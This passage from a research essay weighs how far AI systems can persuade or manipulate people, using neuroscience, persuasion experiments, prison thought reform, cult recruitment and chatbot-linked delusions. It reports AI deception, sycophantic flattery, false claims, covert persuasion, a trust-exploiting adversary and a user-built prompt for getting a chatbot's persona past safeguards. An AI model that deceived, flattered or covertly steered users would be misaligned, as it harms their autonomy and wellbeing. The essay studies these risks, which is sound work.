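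This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a few magic words take over a mind. A message will normally fail if it clashes with everything a person believes and comes from a stranger who gives no reasons.

But this argument is about averages, and listening can benefit people overall even if some speakers exploit some listeners, just as flashes can remain useful signals to fireflies even though predators imitate them. People also evolved their vigilance among other people, whose lies they could often catch because human liars forget details and lose patience, but a superior persuader might do neither.

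Vigilance is also open, in that people accept whatever passes their checks. They should be more receptive to a source that has given them sound arguments and been right for years. A companion could earn this trust honestly for three years, while its user's vigilance worked as it should, and then exploit it in the fourth. The user would have some protection if he could still compare what it told him with what other people said, but a persuader that chose his other sources could remove it.

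### Inputs computed to control a brain

Neuroscientists can already compute images that produce a chosen response in part of a brain. They train an artificial neural network to predict how cells respond to pictures, then use it to design new ones. *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, 2019) applied this method in monkeys to V4, an area partway along the visual pathway. The pictures independently controlled the activity of whole populations of recording sites, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene. According to the paper, the method is "not yet perfect", but more accurate models should bring more accurate control.

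Other researchers have used a living brain's responses to guide the search. In the macaque experiments in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a program showed each picture for a tenth of a second, measured how fast a chosen unit in the visual cortex fired, and used the firing rates to propose the next batch of pictures.

Researchers have extended the approach to humans. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a system that generates 100 pictures in each of 1,000 categories and predicts how a viewer's brain would respond to them. It selects the categories whose pictures come closest to the desired response, then adjusts the pictures to come closer still. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* applies a similar search to computer models of the amygdala. This work is more relevant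 to persuasion because the amygdala is involved in emotion, but a strong response in the model does not show that a picture would frighten a person.

Words can do something similar. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues recorded brain activity in people reading 1,000 varied sentences. They used a language model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language areas, and then to find new sentences predicted to produce an especially strong or weak response. The new sentences had the predicted effects in people the researchers had not studied before. The response depended in large part on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was.

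None of this reaches even the lowest of the four degrees. The macaque experiments scored activity between 50 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared and did not test for lasting effects. A sentence can strongly activate the language areas without convincing its reader. For example, an odd sentence about a teapot might activate them more than a clear argument for changing one's religion.

### Computed inputs that steer choices

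Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) come closer to persuasion in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* because they targeted what people chose. They trained a neural network to imitate people playing a simple game, then trained a second program, the adversary, to exploit the imitation, because training the adversary on humans directly would have taken far too many games. They then tested the adversary on people recruited online, in three different games.

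In the first game, players chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 payments to each. It tried to make players prefer one particular square, and the 157 players chose that square 70% of the time. Simulations show that the adversary could have done this by rewarding its own square until players were in the habit of choosing it, and using up the other square's payments when they were unlikely to notice.

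A 70 to 30 preference, where an even split might have been expected, amounts to about 0.12 bits per choice. This is roughly eleven times the effect of the altered photographs in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments.

The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key whenever they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 symbols and received no information about how players were doing. Players made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

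The third game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random. Another, trained to equalize both sides' earnings, narrowed the gap between them, so the same technique can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

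These results count against the strictest reading of Lakin's claim. A network with no more than ten internal units, built without scanning any player's brain, imitated the players well enough to be used to steer strangers. However, the model had to be of the right kind of mind. An adversary designed to exploit a standard learning algorithm managed only about 58% when the researchers tested it against their imitation of human players.

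The experiments, however, tested only one choice, repeated many times. Players wanted to earn a few cents from start to finish, and the adversary succeeded by exploiting that wish. It also controlled everything a player could learn about the squares. Outside the laboratory, players could have asked each other which square was paying.

### Ten bits a second

How fast people can take things in may limit any persuader. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human perception, thought and action all proceed at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Their other estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The light-sensitive cone cells of a single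 eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but people use almost none of this in what they do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits count only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard.

A person who listened to a persuader for eight hours a day would therefore take in, over a year,

10 × 3,600 × 8 × 365 ≈ 105 million bits,

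or about 13 megabytes. The connections between the neurons of a human brain could hold up to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits by Zheng and Meister's estimate, which they consider far too generous. A year of talk could specify about one five-millionth of that. So nobody could dictate a new brain to someone connection by connection. Even if the true rate of listening were four times higher, this would hardly matter.

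But the limit applies to detail, and a large change may need very little detail. With B bits, a persuader can select among at most 2ᴮ outcomes, but the number of bits doesn't limit how far each outcome is from where the person started. A signalman who can set one lever to left or right controls a single bit, yet he can send a thousand-tonne train to a different city if there is track leading there.

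Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which raising kittens among vertical stripes reorganised some of the wiring in their visual cortex. Edges in the natural world lie at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw a range of only about 40. Learning this restriction perfectly takes log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits, so Zheng and Meister conclude that the kittens learned very little from their surroundings. But those 2 bits affected wiring in many places, because the same lesson applied everywhere in the field of view.

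Some beliefs about people may work the same way. A man who becomes convinced that his brother has never cared about him has, in one sense, accepted an answer to one yes-or-no question. But he may now hear every phone call from his brother differently and reinterpret thirty years of birthdays.

Describing a complete set of values would not take long. If someone recorded a person's attitudes as answers to 10,000 questions, each on a ten-point scale, the list would contain about 33,000 bits, which a reader could take in within an hour at 10 bits per second. She would then know what a stranger cared about, but she would still care about the same things as before. The limit on changing her values is whether she accepts the new ones, which the bandwidth figure does not measure.

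The same arithmetic supports Lakin on one point, that conversation alone could not give anyone a detailed copy of a particular brain to simulate. If a man reveals himself at 10 bits per second, a persuader who watched him for eight hours a day would need nearly five million years to collect as many bits as his neural connections could hold. Zheng and Meister think a brain never needs to represent more than about 5 gigabytes, but collecting even that much would take about 380 years. A persuader would have to rely on what it knew about people in general and adjust it to fit this person, which is roughly what Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did in a game with two squares.

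How much this matters for changing a whole character depends on how exact the result has to be. A persuader who wanted to turn a woman into an exact copy of someone else would have to specify thousands of attitudes and get her to accept each one. A persuader who only wanted her to be devout could let her decide, once she took up the faith, how to dress, whom to avoid and what to teach her children. This would take far fewer bits of information, but the persuader would have less control over what sort of believer she became, and she might use her new convictions to judge the persuader.

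## What persuasion experiments have measured

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far a short conversation moves a person's opinion on a single issue, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The experiments are not designed to change anyone's character. AI systems are now better than skilled humans at shifting opinions in this way. This success is much harder to find outside experiments, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

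### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments in which AI systems and people competed to persuade others in typed conversations. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, but the paper is still a preprint.

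Three of the experiments concerned opinions. Participants rated a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

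The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, raised agreement by about 13 points more on the 100-point scale than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders raised it by less. The table gives the results in points.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
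| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters uses the AI result from their own experiment, which was slightly above the average.)

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Even so, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

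The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

Limiting the AI systems to human length and speed made much more difference. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. Under these limits, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

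### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.4 pence per person and Claude an extra 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. A revised version of the preprint gives the figures as 6.6 and 21.3 pence.

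The sums in the experiment were tiny. Participants had just been given the pound involved, whereas the firm's team had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors during those seven years, or about £36.50 each. The experiment therefore didn't test the canvassers' skill at stopping strangers or at asking them for that much money. It does show that AI systems can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

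In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey, about ten months after most conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the other two. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it gives serious reason to doubt that one good conversation changes someone for long.

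### The election studies

Two papers published in December 2025 showed that chatbots can move political opinions. One of them, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature*, describes four preregistered experiments. Participants talked to a chatbot that supported one side in an election or, in Massachusetts, one side of a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

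The American election experiment recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential vote. According to PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of television advertisements tested in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports a shift of 2.3 points for conversations focused on policy, and says a typical conversation lasted about six minutes. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were about 10 points. The American shifts were probably smaller because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates.

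David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. He pointed out that people may not vote the way they say they will. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

The other paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (preprint 2025; published in *Science*), tested 19 language models on hundreds of political issues. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people in Britain took part, and their opinions moved by around 10 points on average.

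A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a single message written by the same model, or 41% more. The message alone must have moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect did not depend on the model adapting to what a person said. In the preprint, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, while Rand told AFP the figure was around half for Britain.

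Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the person's attitudes and background did little. This suggests that a superior persuader may not need to model its target in detail, but it may only show that a model can learn little about a stranger in 10 minutes. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and others in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

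### A large supply of claims

Several findings suggest that these systems persuade mainly by supplying a lot of apparent evidence. In the *Nature* experiments, chatbots were much less persuasive when forbidden to use facts. In the *Science* study, models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from an unrestricted AI system and about 12 from one held to human length and speed. Across the groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

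Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI systems, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well they felt understood fell by only about 7.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Restricting an AI system changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made between four and five per conversation. The restricted AI systems made more than twice as many and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or made up for the difference in some other way.

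Methods that change opinions may also be less effective at changing actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. But effects on opinions poorly predicted effects on behaviour, and the conversations containing the most information were less effective at getting people to act.

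Claims do not have to be true to persuade people. Rand told AFP that most of the claims in the election experiments were accurate, but that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries. He thinks they were probably reproducing patterns in their training data. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In the *Science* study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Some of the systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

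Rand also warns that an argument made of true claims can mislead when the claims are taken out of context. The pressure group that sends a voter nothing but accurate accident reports relies on this. It takes the group a year, but a chatbot can do the same in 15 minutes.

### Manipulative tactics and earlier comparisons

If persuasion comes mostly from large amounts of apparent evidence, the tactics that people usually call manipulative may contribute less than expected. Nine Google DeepMind studies of Gemini 3 Pro provide some evidence about this. Akbulut and colleagues, whose definition of manipulation centers on weakening a person's ability to reason, ran the studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model and then could act on their final opinion,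 including by committing money.

The model used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed significantly between topics and between countries, so a model that seems harmless when discussing politics with Americans might be harmful when discussing savings with Indians. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed.

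Given this last result, a reviewer who policed persuasion by counting appeals to fear or guilt in transcripts would have a poor guide to which conversations had changed people. A persuader could be very effective without these tactics, or use many of them and be ignored. The count would still measure something that many philosophers consider wrong in itself.

Earlier research makes AI systems look less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling et al., 2025) combined seven studies that compared text by AI systems with text by humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be a lead of half a point.

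The average was near zero, but individual results differed widely in both directions, varying with the model, the topic, and whether the AI system held a conversation or wrote a single message. This variation is a reason not to treat "AI persuasion" as a single quantity. The seven studies date from 2023 to 2025 and involved weaker models than those that beat the debaters, so their results are compatible with the newer ones.

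### The gap between the laboratory and the world

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the experimental results but rates AI's general persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional. He includes building relationships, capturing attention and founding ideologies in this ability, and the experiments test very little of it. His impression is also that AI persuasion has much less reach and impact in the real world than one would expect from professional-level ability, and he gives this more weight than the experiments.

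*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for that impact in the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. More than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

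He finds covert foreign campaigns equally unimpressive. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far an operation spreads. Many had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Much of this evidence doesn't measure the persuasive skill tested in the experiments. An AI-generated film of a candidate in a Trojan horse is an advertisement, and viewers can't ask it questions. Many things besides advertising influence election results, so the absence of a Republican swing is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them. OpenAI's first report covered older models, and investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones.

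Campaign chatbots that exchange text messages with voters are a closer comparison. CBS News reports that one candidate for Congress in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, a rate of 1.7%. A firm that provides such chatbots said that it had sent over 3 million texts and started more than 35,000 conversations, and that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. If so, between about 3,500 and 7,000 people had conversations more than four times as long as the typical one in the debating experiments. The firm has an interest in these numbers, and they do not show that anyone changed their mind. They do show that the difficulty lies in starting conversations, since very few of the texts lead to one.

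Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Volunteers agree to pay attention to a long, dense conversation, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and treat the AI system as a trusted source. A door-to-door canvasser has none of these advantages. Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Using AI saves a useful amount of money, but not enough to transform politics by itself. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

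*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that, in conversations about economic misconceptions, people were harder to persuade if they thought the model was politically biased. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that just labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. People apparently care more about which side they think a model favours than about whether they are hearing from a machine, as Mercier's account of vigilance would predict.

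### Attention that people already give

The best reply to Tadepalli is that many people open a chatbot every day without a campaign having to reach them. Whoever controls the chatbot already has their attention and some of their trust. To test this, an experiment would have to build persuasion into an assistant that people were using for their own purposes.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion by chatbots in a study of 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no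 question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

This is the best evidence so far that laboratory results exaggerate the danger to elections. It also weakens the reply to Tadepalli, because these users were already paying attention to the chatbot. However, people rarely ask an assistant about economic policy, so a chatbot that waits for the topic may get few chances to persuade them. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the topic might have more effect, but users would be more likely to notice. The experiment also concerned a political opinion and lasted eight weeks, while some people spend years with a companion.

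Linch suggests that experiments can understate how persuasive AI systems can be. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments above those of about 78% of users on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Researchers from Zurich then secretly posted the same model's arguments on the forum, and the model reached the 98th percentile for changing minds. Its posts included lies that no ethics committee would normally approve, such as claims to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

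The two tests used different measures, so the gap between 78 and 98 is not a reliable estimate of how much lying helps. The AI system persuaded people very well on ChangeMyView, but people post there because they want others to argue with them, so they were ready to listen. The result supports Tadepalli's claim about attention, even though it comes from outside the laboratory.

### What an average of 13 points means for a person

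These experiments measured changes in a belief about one policy, an intention to vote, or a choice involving a few pence. None tested whether a persuader could fundamentally change someone, and none showed a change in a settled value.

Readers also can't tell much about any particular person from an average. A shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved by 13, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 52 and the rest didn't move at all. Both outcomes are equally useful to a political campaign, which needs only a certain number of votes. Someone who had to persuade one chosen person would do much better in the first case, or if that person belonged to the susceptible quarter.

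Repetition might make small effects larger, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that researchers still need to test. Suppose that a man has one persuasive conversation a month, that each moves him 10 points, and that 40% of any shift survives until the next. His total shift just after each conversation would approach

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points,

and then stop growing. Daily conversations could take him further if each had the same effect, but the tenth repetition of an argument is unlikely to work as well as the first. On the other hand, a persuader who had moved a man's opinion might get him to act on it publicly, which could make it harder for him to drift back.

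Kalla's experiment shows that the size of an effect can be a poor guide to whether anyone crossed a boundary. On the hidden-influence account, the chatbot that secretly argued for eight weeks manipulated its users, although it barely changed them. The open conversation changed them far more and may not have manipulated anyone. A rule that banned only hidden influence would therefore have stopped the less effective method.

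### When there are too many reasons to weigh

The finding about claims is a harder problem for views that draw the boundary at a person's reasoning. On these views, an influence is acceptable if it gives someone reasons to weigh, and an AI system that produces 37 checkable claims in a conversation seems to do that. The listener reads the claims, understands them and revises his opinion, so if "bypassing" is taken literally, the system has not bypassed his reasoning or crossed the boundary.

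But 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. If each took two minutes to check, he would need about an hour and a quarter. He has to take most of them on trust, and he may treat their number as a sign that the case is strong. That number is weak evidence if the same system could produce as many claims for the other side. In the American election experiment, chatbots moved voters towards Harris and towards Trump using the same general method.

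Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect of AI persuasion on public knowledge depends on how truthful it is compared with the persuasion it replaces. An accurate chatbot also has a good defense in that more information is better than less, and that politicians mislead people too. These arguments don't cover accurate claims that all favor one side, because someone who only wanted the listener to be well informed would have included the best evidence against the policy.

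By that test, however, the debaters also steered their listeners, since they had instructions to argue for one side and moved people by 8 to 10 points. When held to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters, so a skilled person could have achieved about seven-tenths of the AI systems' effect by ordinary argument. A boundary strict enough to prevent all of that effect would also prevent a good advocate from persuading people.

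Only the remaining three-tenths came from exceeding human limits, and Dalrymple's idea of operating conditions fits this part best. An AI system might overload a listener with facts, much as the drug company overloaded its patient with 40,000 pages, and again it is hard to say how many are too many. A pensions expert could weigh many more claims about the retirement age than someone who had never thought about it. In the experiments, the AI systems' lead over humans was indeed larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4).

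## What prolonged influence has done to people

A 14-minute conversation cannot show whether years of influence could remake a whole character, the most ambitious of the four degrees of success. But researchers have studied influence over much longer periods in Communist prisons in China and Korea, in new religious movements, and among heavy users of chatbots. The prisons used hunger and chains as well as talk. The religious movements mostly used no force, and a chatbot can only send messages. Comparing these cases helps show how much of the change depended on permitted inputs.

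### Thought reform in prison

In the early 1950s, China's new Communist government put much of the population through "thought reform", a programme of study groups, written autobiographies and mutual criticism meant to produce a new kind of person. Several hundred Western missionaries, professionals and business people went through some version of it in Chinese prisons, and several thousand captured soldiers met a milder form in Korea. Journalists called it brainwashing, but the psychologist Edgar Schein preferred "coercive persuasion". His *Brainwashing*, written around 1960, reviewed what he, the psychiatrist Robert Lifton and others had learned about it.

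Schein describes an initial phase of "unfreezing", which wore down a prisoner's strength, his ties to other people and his picture of himself. The prisoner had too little food and sleep. His guards let no letters in or out and allowed him only Communist newspapers. If they manacled his hands behind his back, he depended on his cell mates to feed him, usually Chinese prisoners further along in their own reform. The cell mates believed he was guilty and that only stubbornness kept him from admitting it. They pressed him day and night for weeks or months and accepted only a confession they considered sincere.

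The prisoner's attitudes began to change when he came to see his cell mates as people who were sincerely trying to improve themselves. He felt guilty about hating them and tried to see his past as they did. For example, he might decide that an innocent letter about a trip through farmland had given economic information to an enemy. The cell mates also appealed to values he already held, such as unselfishness. They pointed out to priests that missions employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys, and they said that taking up too much room while asleep was a sign of selfishness. When he started to confess in the right way, they gave him support and company after months of contempt.

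Some of these criticisms were fair, and the prisoner did think about them, but he was exhausted, afraid of dying in prison and unable to talk to anyone who disagreed.

### How many prisoners changed

Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Americans and Europeans went through the full process. Most of the others were in badly run prisons or sat through study sessions as a daily ritual. He counts brainwashing as successful if a prisoner still held Communist attitudes and repeated his confession after leaving China, and he calls this "a rare outcome". He thinks it required both a predisposed prisoner and a skilfully run group cell.

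Several of the Americans who seemed to have changed when they reached Hong Kong later wondered how they could ever have believed what they had professed. Several wavered between the two sides. Several others had changed for good and still thought themselves guilty, and some were grateful to the Chinese. This last group is the nearest real counterpart to Mele's Beth, who endorsed the values that brainwashers had given her.

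Schein reports only "several" lasting converts, without an exact number. They were rare among Western prisoners as a whole, but it is fairer to compare them with the 50 or so who had the full treatment. If "several" means four or five, about one in ten of that group changed permanently. Almost all the successful cases came from a single prison in Peking, which Schein thinks was partly because its staff were more skilled and more motivated. This is some evidence that better persuaders could have changed more people with the same methods.

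There was virtually no ideological conversion in the Korean camps. More than 40% of the prisoners died within the first six months of captivity, mostly from hunger, cold and illness. The survivors then had to attend daily lectures, which were often so crude that they undermined themselves. One lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. kayej writes in the partisan essay *CIA, MKULTRA and the Cover-up of U.S. Germ Warfare* that 22 former prisoners declined to go home. Even if that figure is right and all 22 were sincere converts, they were less than 1% of the several thousand whom the Chinese tried to indoctrinate.

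The camps changed how many prisoners acted but changed the values of hardly any. Captors got them to sign peace petitions and make radio broadcasts, often by small steps. According to Global Dashboard, a prisoner would admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then share it with a group or on the radio. In *Brainwashing in Korea*, a newspaper report from 1957, a US Air Force surgeon claims that about 70% of captured Americans became traitors. Schein reports estimates of collaboration from 10% to 70%, depending on what people counted as collaboration, and attributes most of it to the struggle to survive.

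Nobody can say exactly how much of the change in the Peking prison depended on force, because everyone who went through the group cell was a captive. The reversals after release suggest that a good deal depended on surroundings. Schein thought a change would last if it fitted the person's other values and if people at home supported it. Almost every visitor to China noticed how alike people spoke and acted, but much of this conformity was probably on the surface, since Mao got a burst of criticism when he invited it in his "Hundred Flowers" speech.

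### Who joined the Unification Church

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Korea in 1954, and in the 1970s it became notorious in the West for converting educated young people. Some of them changed their lives completely. The sociologist Eileen Barker met one member with a good history degree from Cambridge who had given up his career prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street. Members also agreed to marry people they had just met. Many parents concluded that the church had brainwashed their children, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them.

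To find out how people came to join the church, Barker used questionnaires, lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time, and interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for eight hours or more. She also followed over a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops near London in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's review of her original book (1984), 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

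An American study by Galanter, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), found much the same. It tested people during a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71% left, and 9% eventually joined, which is nearly a third of those who stayed beyond the second day. Looking only at the people still there in the third week would have made the workshops seem far more powerful than they were. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late, which suggests that friends and family had kept the others from joining. But Barker puts the study's size at 104 people, so the comparison included only about nine joiners.

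Barker's opponents accused her of being an apologist for the church, which had invited her to study it. But she had insisted on independent funding and a full list of British members to sample from, and an American researcher found similar figures, so her numbers are fairly trustworthy. A method that fails with 96 people out of 100 is not irresistible, but 4% is a high success rate for a church that asks people to commit their whole lives to it.

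All these people had already agreed to come to a workshop, so the rate among people chosen at random would presumably have been lower. The hosts did use pressure. The Spectator reports that they never left a guest alone and showered guests with attention. In Liverpool, they told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. But Barker stresses in *The Unification Church* (2018) that the movement also offered young people something they felt, or could easily come to feel, was missing from their lives, and that its religious teaching attracted many of them. These converts may already have been looking for the kind of answers the church offered.

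The church also had years to influence its members' children, starting from birth, but Barker found that a large majority of the first generation to grow up in the movement had left it. That is a poor result after such long access, although people who leave a church don't necessarily give up everything it taught.

Unification workshops are therefore better evidence than the prisons of what permitted inputs can do. They led some people to change their beliefs, work, friends and marriages without locking anyone in. But the church, like the demagogue, depended on receptive people and could not choose who would change.

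### Delusions after long conversations with chatbots

A chatbot affects its user only through permitted input, and some users have formed extraordinary beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had. Some believed they had made discoveries such as faster-than-light travel. Others thought they had awakened a conscious machine or fallen in love with one. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

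The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model label them and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the ideas under discussion, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. Conversations typically continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages.

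The users also took an active part. Unlike a prisoner in Peking, one user worked hard to keep the influence going. This person asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations and kept improving it.

Moore and colleagues chose logs because they showed delusions, and they had no comparison group of people who chatted for as long and stayed well. Their study therefore cannot show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused them.

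Hospital records give a rough idea of how often chatbot use worsens psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 such cases, or 0.013%. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and to have brought on symptoms in only 3 previously healthy people. Most of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, but 17 were in their first psychotic episode, so people may be especially vulnerable when psychosis is just beginning.

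The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases where a clinician had written about the chatbot. Bergson and colleagues also quote OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, but many of them would have been ill without it.

Individual cases show how hard it is to separate a chatbot's influence from other causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man with drug-induced mania whose chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that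 she had supernatural powers. But by the time her parents took her to hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and habits interact with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to make things up. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, describes a typical course in which a person starts with practical tasks, moves on to personal questions, and then enters a loop where the chatbot endorses each idea and the user builds on it. If this is right, the chatbot mostly takes people further in a direction they had already chosen. This can do terrible harm, but it differs from leading someone to a belief the persuader picked beforehand.

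### Attachment to companions

Controlled experiments avoid self-selection because the researchers decide who uses an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. For most people, a few weeks with a companion do not seem to be enough to cause addiction.

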